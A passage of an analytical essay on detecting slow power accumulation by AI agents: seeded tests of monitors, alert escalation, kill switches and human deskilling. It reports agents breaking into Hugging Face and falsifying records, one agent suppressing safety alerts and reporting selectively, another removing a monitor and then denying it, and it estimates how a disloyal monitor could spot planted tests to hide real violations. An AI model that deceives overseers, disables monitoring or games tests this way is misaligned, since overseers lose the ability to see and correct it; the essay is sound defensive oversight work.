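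These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count comes largely from pattern-matching in a copy of the board, which anyone with the data could repeat using ordinary software. The finding that agents hardly ever tried to deceive people deserves much less confidence, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's search and its judgement of what counted as deception, and because it is the finding a sympathetic analyst would be most likely to produce.

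### Tracing random messages to their source

The investigators' most productive check began with the message board instead of the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and told an analyst to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one. They first used the 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and more transparent rule.

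With the larger set, the analyst traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that produced them. It found a likely author for six others and failed on one. The investigators inferred that agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps.

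This check could expose missing records because the investigators drew the messages from a separate source, unaffected by which transcripts OpenAI selected. The locations the analyst reported were also easy to verify. Finding one message among hundreds of long transcripts takes an AI, but a person can open a reported location and see whether the message matches. If someone opened 30 of the 93 locations and found all of them correct, the share of false matches would probably be below 10 per cent. An analyst's failure to find a message is harder to verify, as OpenAI's second search showed when it doubled the number of authors found.

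An AI company could use the same method for an aggregate check. Staff would draw 100 random entries from an independent record, such as the network log or a supplier's list of machine-hours, and require the AI analyst to match each one to an approved task in the agents' transcripts. Entries it can't match reflect either gaps in the records or unapproved activity. The result doesn't depend on the analyst's opinion of what looks suspicious.

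### Other checks that people can finish

Investigators can test some of the analyst's work against answers it has not seen. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the analysts estimated the times from occasional actions that revealed the time. The investigators tested this method by hiding each known time in turn and comparing it with the estimate. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was around nine hours. They also obtained the true times of 20 actions from OpenAI, and the estimates were off by at most a few minutes. But known times tend to be close together, so hiding them one at a time does little to test the estimates in long stretches without any.

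People should also read some raw records that no analyst has chosen, because an analyst can select ten accurate excerpts that together give a false impression. Checking each excerpt against its transcript would not reveal this. Wijk and colleagues read some randomly chosen passages as well as the ones their analysts recommended. A short program, not an analyst, should pick the random records.

Giving the same question to two analysts helps in a different way, because each disagreement marks a record that a person ought to read. The second analyst should not see the first one's answer. It should preferably run on another developer's model, since similar models tend to miss the same things. The overlap between two searches also gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose a second search for falsified transcripts had found 60, of which 48 were among the 96 that the first had found. The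 first search would then have caught 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent, of the cases known from the second. If it caught 80 per cent of all cases, the true number would be 96 / 0.8 = 120, or in general

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

This estimate assumes that the searches fail independently. If both miss the same well-hidden cases, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low, so 120 would be closer to a minimum.

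Finally, the person who commissions the analysis can decide what form its claims take. Someone can verify "Agent A used credential B at this point in transcript C" by checking one record. To verify "About 7 per cent of agents falsified an entry", a person has to check a random sample that includes both transcripts the analyst flagged and transcripts it did not. Nobody can verify "no other agent did this" from a few records, however well the analyst documents it. An aggregate check depends heavily on claims of this last kind, because a total is correct only if the analyst has left nothing out.

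### Seeded tests

A seeded test gives some evidence of whether a monitor leaves violations out of its reports. Staff plant a known violation in the records, keep the list of planted cases secret, and see whether the monitor reports it. For example, they might add a false record of an agent keeping a credential after its task ended. Staff know what they added, so they can then subtract the planted gains from the total.

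The arithmetic is the same as for finding false records in a random sample, with missed violations in place of false records. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of violations has a 4.6 per cent chance of catching all 60 in a series of 60 tests. Sixty tests without a miss are therefore strong evidence that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit after *n* tests without a miss is

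1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Tests | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

Ruling out a miss rate above 5 per cent takes about 60 tests, and ruling out one above 1 per cent takes about 300. At one test each working day, 60 tests take about three months and 300 take more than a year. The company may well replace the monitor with a new model in that time, and the count should then start again because the old results came from a different monitor.

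The results can also be used to correct the recorded total. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of planted gains, a recorded total of 80 units suggests a true total of about 100. In the earlier example of an agent that gains one unit a day, a monitor with a miss rate of 5 per cent would delay the alarm only from day 100 to about day 105. That delay is acceptable for many purposes, and 60 tests would be enough to establish the miss rate.

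These figures apply only to violations like the planted ones. A monitor that catches every leftover credential may still miss unusual uses of compute. Sixty copies of one violation with only the names changed are closer to one test than to 60, so staff should vary the resource, the size of the gain and the kind of work surrounding the violation. They should include gains that look trivial, because a monitor that reports only dramatic violations will miss salami tactics. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would be good source material because they contain falsified entries that investigators have confirmed, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

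### Paying the monitor to find violations

The economist David Rahman gave a theoretical reason for secret tests in his 2012 paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* An employer who can't observe a worker hires a monitor to do it. If the monitor does its job well, the worker never shirks. But then the monitor can stop looking and still report every day that the worker worked, and the report will be correct. Hiring someone to watch the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because the second monitor can shirk in the same way.

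In Rahman's solution, the employer occasionally gives the worker a secret order to shirk for the day and rewards the monitor for reporting the shirking. The employer can tell whether the report is right without observing anything, because the employer gave the order. The monitor doesn't know which days the worker has been told to shirk, and so has a reason to look every day.

The reward must be large enough to justify the effort of looking. If looking takes the monitor one unit of effort a day and the employer orders shirking on 2 per cent of days, looking earns the reward once in 50 days, so the reward must be worth more than 50 units. At 1 per cent, it must be worth more than 100. The employer can therefore make the ordered shirking very rare if the reward grows to match. The employer must also penalize false reports, or the monitor could report shirking every day without looking. The worker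 must keep the order secret, since a worker who is friendly with the monitor could tell it which days to look, and they could share the reward.

Airports use a similar method. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result. The airport learns how often each screener misses a planted threat, and the screener has a reason to keep looking through thousands of harmless bags. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Planted threats make targets less rare, so they should also improve detection of real threats if screeners cannot tell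 the two apart.

Screeners care about their jobs and pay. An AI monitor has neither, but a developer can use the results of seeded tests to train it or decide whether to keep using it. Whether these consequences would influence its behavior depends on its goals. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents ran experiments whose results would help other agents, even though running them was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Some thought they had already lost their chance to pass and had little to lose, but others had plenty of budget left. A monitor with the same priorities might accept a bad score to protect other agents.

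Most agents in the attack did care about their scores, and they put enormous effort into understanding and deceiving the scorer. A monitor trying to score well on seeded tests could look for violations, as its developer intends, or for the list of planted cases. The list should therefore be stored where no AI system can read it, and people or simple software should plant the cases. If another copy of the monitor's model wrote the test cases, it could mark them in a way that only a copy would notice, like the worker who tips off the monitor.

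### When a monitor recognises tests

A disloyal monitor that could always recognise planted violations would report all of them and hide the real ones. It would pass 300 tests out of 300, but the 1 per cent limit on its miss rate calculated from those tests would not apply to real violations. Seeded tests are therefore reliable only to the extent that the planted violations resemble real ones.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. A disloyal monitor would have to make a similar judgement. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. Both did better on transcripts of agents' work than on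 ordinary chat. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

A careful monitor that could tell tests from real violations with 83 per cent accuracy would hide a violation only when it was confident that nobody had planted it. If it hid everything it thought was probably real, it would soon fail several tests. To estimate what share of real violations a careful monitor could hide, assume that it scores each violation by how much it looks like a test, and that the scores for tests and for real violations follow bell curves of equal width. The table below shows the share it could hide while failing one test in 100. The last column applies this to the agent that gains one unit a day, with an alarm at 100 units.

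| How often the monitor ranks a test above a real violation | Real violations it can hide | Day of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1% | 101 |
| 83% | 16% | 120 |
| 92% | 37% | 158 |
| 99% | 83% | about 600 |

A disloyal monitor that recognised tests with the accuracy Needham and colleagues measured could delay the alarm by about three weeks. At 99 per cent accuracy, it could delay the alarm by more than a year, and its roughly three failures in 300 tests would look like ordinary error. The method gradually becomes less effective as monitors get better at recognising tests, but the people running the tests would see no change in the results.

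Staff can mix planted violations with real ones that people have confirmed, and test whether several strong models, including one from another developer, can tell them apart. If the models do much better than chance, the planted cases need more work. The most convincing ones will probably be real past violations with new names and dates. A monitor's model could deliberately do badly at this task, as GPT-6 Astra could in OpenAI's tests. A poor result from another developer's model is more reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the monitor would do equally badly.

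Models also make mistakes about when people are checking them. The agents on the message board were sure that a scorer would read their transcripts, but there was no scorer. A monitor that wrongly believes it is being tested will report more than it needs to, so uncertainty about testing helps the developer. Those agents also openly discussed falsifying their records in their written reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. A monitor may likewise write in its reasoning that it suspects a case is a test. Staff should look for this, but they can't assume that a monitor has no suspicion just because it doesn't mention any.

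When real violations come to light by other means, for example because a supplier's bill does not match the total or another company complains, staff can check whether the monitor had reported them. A monitor cannot easily prepare for this check. If it caught 297 of 300 planted violations but only 12 of 20 that came to light independently, an ordinary error rate of 1 per cent cannot explain the eight misses. The reason may be innocent, since violations that surface in other ways could be unusually hard for a monitor to see, but it could also be that the monitor recognises the planted violations as tests.

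### Seeding a pattern that takes months

Most seeded tests plant a single event, whereas salami tactics consist of many events that each look harmless. A monitor might catch every planted credential and still miss a group of agents gaining small amounts of many kinds of power over six months. To test for that, staff would have to plant the whole pattern. In a single stream of records, they could complete only two six-month patterns a year, so 60 tests would take 30 years. If the monitor caught all four patterns planted in the first two years, its miss rate for slow patterns could still be as high as 53 per cent.

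Running the tests in parallel is faster. A company with 60 separate projects could plant a slow pattern in the records of each and have 60 results after six months. But so many planted patterns could distort the company-wide total unless staff kept careful track of them. The patterns would also be similar, because the same few people would have made them at the same time, so a monitor that recognised one might recognise the rest.

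Staff could also plant patterns in copies of last year's records and have the monitor work through them from the beginning, which can produce dozens of results in a few weeks. However, the altered records are hard to keep consistent. An agent that gains access in March leaves traces in April's transcripts, the network logs, the bills and other agents' messages, and staff would have to change all of these to match. One contradiction might reveal the test. The monitor may also be able to tell from dates elsewhere in the material that the records are old, and it could then report everything at no loss to itself.

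The part of the check that ordinary software performs is much easier to test. In an afternoon, staff can run the cumulative sum test on a thousand copies of the compute log, each with 5 hours a day added in a different pattern. The program processes an altered log the same way as a genuine one. This is another reason to leave the adding up to simple software and limit the AI monitor to judging single events, which staff can test often enough to learn something. If the AI monitor decides only whether each gain belongs to an approved task, 60 tests of that decision take three months, and the program can combine the decisions into a total over any number of years.

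## Getting alarms to people who can act

A monitor's findings have no effect until they reach someone who can halt a run or withdraw access. AI systems now make many of the decisions about how serious a finding is, how to summarise it, whom to tell and how soon. A company can run as many agents and monitors as it has processors for, but few people have the authority to act, and they can read only a few cases a day, so escalation is the bottleneck in an aggregate check. Staff who run seeded tests should count a test as passed only when the finding has reached the right person, because a test that stops at the monitor's report doesn't test escalation.

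### Two cases from October 2026

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed on its Alignment Research Blog that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack and not to post anything there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that the agent at first judged that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, but later reversed that judgement and had the alerts suppressed, although a subagent had warned against it. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out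 the suppressed alerts.

In the second case, on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was changing a program to match an existing piece of code. Another agent had already told it never to disable the program's monitor. The Astra agent removed the monitor anyway and reported the work as finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

OpenAI rated neither case P0, its highest severity level and the only one that pages its security team immediately, and no safeguard stopped either run automatically. Neither agent was attacking anything, so the ratings make sense if severity means immediate damage, but they suit a fault in the monitoring itself less well, because the harm is whatever goes unseen afterwards. An AI that was accumulating power would gain most from a fault that looks like a coding mistake and pages nobody. A company could grade such faults by what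 they might hide, though staff would soon stop treating pages as urgent if every broken monitor triggered one. Requiring a person to look at each fault within one working day would be a reasonable compromise.

An OpenAI researcher clarified that two of the company's agents had weakened the monitoring of the software they were working on, but that neither had disabled the monitoring of itself. Headlines such as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) had given the impression that the agents had escaped supervision. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off, though the agent itself was still monitored.

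This is reassuring for a single agent, because its own transcript will show what it did. It is less reassuring for power accumulation, because if the unmonitored program starts further agents, the transcripts that monitors read may end at the first launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) cites a cybersecurity researcher's warning that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it. The warning applies almost as well to an agent that can disable the monitoring of another copy of itself.

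OpenAI wrote that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, the cause may be benign over-persistence, in which an agent pushes past whatever seems to stand between it and a finished task, or a tendency to evade misalignment monitoring in particular. OpenAI plans to compare the two explanations with paired evaluations, rerun agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. The pairs could, for example, set the same task once with a monitor in the way and once with an unrelated component in the way. An agent that discarded mainly monitors would be much more worrying than a careless one that discarded both equally often.

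OpenAI's first fix was to change Auto-Review, an automated check required for all internal use of its coding agent Codex. OpenAI already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures, and has now given it specific instructions about misalignment monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement. TechRadar adds that OpenAI had not previously required misalignment monitoring for models comparable to GPT-6 Luna. Some workloads may therefore have run unmonitored without breaking any rule.

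### How alerts reach people at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitor had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. If there were 30 million sessions, that is one alert for every 30,000. These figures cover only the sessions the monitor reviewed, so the lack of top-level alerts was not evidence about activity elsewhere. OpenAI later acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where its misalignment monitors were not running.

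A study by Carlucci and colleagues for the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, covered in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, found that OpenAI's review of a coding session arrived about 30 minutes after the session, when a person might already have merged the agent's code. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a newer system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer now checks agents in Codex and frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever they summarise their earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The delay that Carlucci and colleagues found therefore no longer describes OpenAI's review process, at least for these workloads.

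The check at each summary deals with the risk that a model will alter the summaries it uses to continue its work. In September, OpenAI disclosed 27 instances of an unreleased model doing this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

A person hears of a case only if the reviewer flags it and the investigative agent passes it on. For sensitive workloads, the case must also pass a comparison with network logs. When paging is switched on, high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Suppose the reviewer, the investigative agent and the log comparison would each, on their own, wrongly drop 10 per cent of serious cases. People would hear of 73 per cent of serious cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the three stages fail independently, and up to 90 per cent if they tend to drop the same cases. Shared mistakes therefore do less harm when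 a case must pass every stage than when any one of several monitors can raise an alarm.

OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this simulation itself and has published no independent validation. The replay also tested only a break-in, the kind of event the route handles best.

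When a monitor at OpenAI flags a sample from training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged, because a model that lost reward when its reasoning revealed misbehavior might learn to hide its reasoning. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the people who receive the alert have to make any correction.

Carlucci and colleagues found that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week, while Pistillo and colleagues reported that people review 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts. The figures may describe different periods or different stages of the process, but by either one, AI systems settle more than 99.9 per cent of flagged cases.

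When people outside an AI developer use its models, alarms often reach only the customer. OpenAI's monitoring of external use does not routinely pass flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. Customers are well placed to judge a single odd session, but they can't see whether the same model has been gaining a little extra access at hundreds of other companies.

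People who do receive an alert increasingly ask an AI what it means. Engineers at OpenAI now use a high-speed mode of Codex by default when they respond to incidents. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* describes a commercial product that responds to alerts in place of the on-call engineer, closes the cases it can, and contacts engineers only when it judges that it needs them. The vendor says training raised its model's success rate in a single investigation from 6.9 to 38.8 per cent on a set of test incidents. If the AI wrongly closes a case, a faulty server will usually cause noticeable problems again, but a slow gain in power might not.

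### How a slow pattern disappears

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a week. A first screen flags 20,000 of them, an AI reviewer confirms a real breach in 1,000, and the 100 that it grades as moderate or serious go to people. One group of agents is accumulating credentials by keeping 20 a week that it should have given up, each in a different session. The first screen catches 16 of these sessions. The reviewer confirms all 16 and correctly grades them as minor, because one leftover credential does little harm, so none of them go to people.

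| Stage | All sessions, per week | The group's sessions, per week | The group's sessions, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session takes place | 1,000,000 | 20 | 520 |
| First screen flags it | 20,000 | 16 | 416 |
| AI reviewer confirms a breach | 1,000 | 16 | 416 |
| A person sees it | 100 | 0 | 0 |

After six months the group holds 520 extra credentials. The monitors have found 416 of them and described each one accurately, but no person has heard of any. A perfect first screen would have added accurate findings on the other 104, but nobody would have read those either.

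Occasional mistakes by the reviewer would hardly help. If it graded 1 per cent of minor cases as moderate, people would receive about four of the group's cases over the six months, among about 2,600 others. Whoever opened one of the four would find a single leftover credential and close the case.

The company can detect the group by adding up the minor findings, but how quickly depends on which ones it adds together. The reviewer grades about 900 cases a week as minor. If that count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 30 (the square root of 900), so the group's 16 extra cases raise it by roughly half a standard deviation. The cumulative sum test takes about 38 weekly readings to detect a rise of that size. If 90 of the 900 cases normally concern credentials and the company counts those separately, the standard deviation is about 9.5, the rise is 1.7 standard deviations,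 and the test takes only about five weeks. Better still, the company could keep a total for each project, with a limit of 40 unexplained credentials. The recorded total would be 48 by the end of the third week, which is over the limit.

This works only if each of the monitor's findings states what the agent gained, how much, and for which project. A grade alone, such as "minor policy breach", can't be added to other findings to show how much the agent has accumulated.

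### Rules that no AI may waive

In both October cases, an agent reasoned about whether the monitoring should stay in place and then removed it. A fixed rule enforced by ordinary software leaves no room for such reasoning. For example, the software could block any change that might stop a monitor from running, or stop its alerts from reaching people, until a named person approved it, whatever an AI thought of the change. The new instructions to Auto-Review fall short of this because a reviewer still has to decide whether a change amounts to disabling the monitor. Automatically terminating workloads that lack an adequate safety case comes closer to a fixed rule.

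Fixed rules catch harmless actions as well as suspicious ones, and people have to review them all. If agents propose 30 changes a week to monitors and alert settings, and each takes a person ten minutes, review takes five hours a week, which is manageable. The same rule for every new credential could easily produce thousands of requests a week, and people would approve them without looking. A company can therefore sustain only a few such rules. The best candidates are actions that are rare in honest work and could hide other actions, and changes to monitoring fit both criteria better than almost anything else an agent does.

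A rule can also set a minimum grade for a type of finding, which the reviewer could raise but never lower. In the funnel, a rule that no AI may close a case involving a credential more than 30 days past the end of its task would alert people to the group about a month after it started. A person would then see 16 such cases a week, plus any caused by honest carelessness. If there were a hundred careless cases, the company would do better to cancel old credentials automatically than to ask people to review them.

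### Treating silence as an alarm

When the GPT-6.1 Sol agent suppressed its workload's alerts, the people who should have received them got none, just as they would have if nothing had gone wrong. A company can tell the two situations apart by expecting a regular signal and reacting when it doesn't arrive.

People may notice anyway when a busy route goes silent. If a team receives an average of 14 alerts a day, the probability of a day without any by chance is e⁻¹⁴, or less than one in a million. On a route that carries one top-level alert a year, silence doesn't suggest a fault, because 11 months out of 12 are silent even when the route works. Watching the company-wide flow of alerts wouldn't have helped in October either, because the suppression affected a single workload. Every workload therefore needs to send its own test alert at set times, along the same path as a real one.

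A company should also compare the number of findings the monitor recorded with the number staff received. The two counts would differ if an agent let the test alerts through but suppressed real ones. In the October case the monitor kept recording, so this comparison would have revealed the problem.

Alerting people whenever a workload misses its hourly signal can produce many false alarms. If 10,000 workloads each miss one signal every 1,000 hours for innocent reasons, people would receive ten false alarms an hour. It is better for software to pause the workload and leave its owner to find out why the signal stopped. Nobody has to read an alarm, and an owner who wants the workload running again has a reason to repair its monitoring.

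OpenAI has built a stopping mechanism like this. Its *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the software running the model checks each job's identifier with Control Room before producing output. If Control Room is unavailable, every request is denied. OpenAI announced the service on 9 November and says that every research workload using agents must now be linked to an approved safety case, so part of its October plan appears to be in force.

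Engineers can also tire of such a design, because an outage of the service stops all research that depends on it. After a few outages, they will want an exception for urgent jobs. Those exceptions should fall under the fixed rule on monitoring changes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

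### Sending people a random share

OpenAI takes a random 5 per cent of the traffic that its first screen does not flag and sends it to the next stage, an AI reviewer, because it is still finding out whether the screen recognises unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This sample can reveal misbehaviour that the screen misses only if the reviewer catches it.

People could also read a random sample, but its value depends heavily on where they draw it from. In the funnel, 980,000 sessions a week pass the first screen without a flag, and only four of them belong to the group. If people read 50 of those sessions each week, they would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing any of the group's sessions in six months. If they read 50 of the 900 minor cases each week instead, they would see about 23 of the group's cases in the same period. One person who read all 23 might well notice that they came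 from the same project, but five people who divided them up probably would not.

People should also read a separate sample of the 19,000 flags that the reviewer dismisses each week, to estimate how often it dismisses a real breach. If they read 50 a week for six weeks and find none among the 300, the reviewer's error rate on dismissed flags is probably below 1 per cent. Even so, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean nearly 190 missed breaches a week.

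In the example, reading fifty more random cases a week would increase people's workload by half. Almost all of those cases would be harmless, and people lose focus when the work is heavy and dull. A company that can review only one sample should draw it from the minor cases, where slow accumulation is most likely to end up.

### Showing people totals

Of these choices, only showing people running totals reduces what they have to read. A single page listing each project's unexplained credentials, compute and permissions beside its original baseline could replace the 900 minor findings a week. Ordinary software can produce this page from the monitors' findings, and from independent records where they exist.

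OpenAI already does some counting across cases. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's alignment reviewers compare reports to identify recurring patterns, and *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) discusses tracking misalignment flags over the course of training. These efforts count misbehaviour, whereas an aggregate check counts what agents have gained. The October disclosure still shows why it helps to look across cases. A single deployment launched without monitoring could be an oversight, but OpenAI learned from several of them that it had a gap in how it enforced monitoring.

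A rising total is easier to ignore than an alert. An alert is tied to an event, and somebody has to close it. When a total goes from 31 to 34, nothing forces a decision, so a reader can put it off until next week, when the total will be 37. This is the same problem as Schelling's wading child, where each step seems too small to require a response. Crossing the limit must therefore open a case that only a person can close.

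### Who has the authority to act

An alarm about an AI's accumulated power is useless if it reaches people who can only comment on it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks name nobody with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They also found nobody named to assess catastrophic risk from internal use or to file quarterly summaries, although California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to do both.

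OpenAI has since made some roles clearer. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, names an advisory group and a board committee that may review its decisions. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, any employee can flag misalignment for investigation and ask the company to disclose it, although ITPro points out that technical staff decide whether that happens. Worried employees can therefore raise an alarm without depending on an AI's grading. However, a committee responds slowly to an alarm, and employees can flag only what they have noticed.

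Control Room lets a researcher or a monitoring system stop a job. In the funnel, the group's credentials come from 520 sessions that could belong to dozens of jobs. Each job might have an approved safety case and no more than a few minor findings, so a researcher could defend every job individually. Someone with authority over the whole group, including projects run by colleagues who will object, has to decide whether to stop them all.

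Stopping the jobs would not undo the accumulation either. CIOL explains that a job's underlying process may keep running after Control Room withdraws its authorisation, although it can get no more output from the model. Credentials the agents have already collected would presumably stay valid until someone cancelled them. The person who receives an alarm about a total therefore needs the power to take back access and compute as well as to stop agents.

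For each total, a company could name an owner and a deputy, set a deadline for their response, and decide what happens if neither responds. This default can be mild because slow growth leaves time. For example, if nobody has answered within two working days, the project's agents could keep the access they have but receive no more. A false alarm would then delay some new work, and the people waiting for that work would have a reason to get the owner to check the total.

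## Keeping people able to detect and stop accumulation

The owner of a total may have to check an alarm without help from the AI that raised it, and then stop agents that the company relies on every day. A company can lose the ability to do either through small, reasonable steps, much as an AI can gain power.

### How the ability disappears

Suppose twelve people at a company can investigate agents from raw logs and transcripts. The company installs a much faster AI analyst, so the twelve start with its summaries and open the records only when something looks odd. Over the next two years, four of them leave, and the company replaces only one because the workload has fallen. A software update breaks the old transcript search tool, and nobody repairs it because only three people still use it. A manager then ends manual checks because they found nothing last year that the AI had missed. Each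 decision is easy to defend, but together they leave the company with no view of the agents except the AI's summaries.

The manager's argument is weaker than it sounds, because the checks would probably have found nothing even if agents were wrongly keeping credentials. In the earlier example, a group of agents wrongly keeps 20 credentials a week among a million sessions. Someone who read 50 random sessions a week would have about a 5 per cent chance of opening even one of the group's sessions in a year.

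*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar process oversight saturation. Agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output, repeated approval requests wear them down, and eventually they may lose the knowledge needed to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before any failure gets through. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who rarely watched their agents work and relied on checking the finished output. That was usually adequate because the tasks were small, but on longer tasks a quick look let subtle errors through.

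A company could run an aggregate check on its own staff by comparing two measures with a fixed baseline, the hours people spend on raw records and the number of people who have completed an investigation without AI in the past year. If that capacity shrinks by 7 per cent a quarter, no single quarterly review is likely to cause alarm, but only 42 per cent of it will be left after three years.

### Bainbridge's argument

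The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then expect the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Watching gives them no practice, so their manual skill fades. They also lose their feel for the process, which people build by controlling it and seeing the results. Yet taking over after a failure requires more skill than usual.

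The first supervisors learned their skills before the automation arrived, so the arrangement can seem to work for years, but their successors never learn those skills. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because operators get the fewest chances to practise on them.

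The operators she described supervised plants that changed little from year to year, but investigators at an AI company have to understand code and working practices that agents are constantly changing. The investigators' knowledge can go out of date even if their skills don't decline, and a training course from two years ago may be of little use.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

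The best-known measurement of this kind of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

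The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors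 may move their attention to other parts of the job once a tool reliably does one part. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three phases. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That last figure was no real change from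 the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

The Norwegian trial deserves more weight because it is larger and was planned in advance. But its experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, and people have little reason to depend on a tool that doesn't help them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and even concluded that AI during initial training improved the quality of their later work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

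Even the Polish result would be a modest problem for oversight of AI. A proportional fall of about a fifth would lower a human catch rate from 30 to 24 per cent and raise the overall miss rate in the earlier example from 4.2 to 4.5 per cent. Ending the human check would raise the miss rate to about 6 per cent. Doctors keep examining patients when the AI is on, but an investigator who only reads an AI's summaries no longer does the underlying task. Neither study measured what happens to people who stop doing the task.

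### Learning a system with an AI's help

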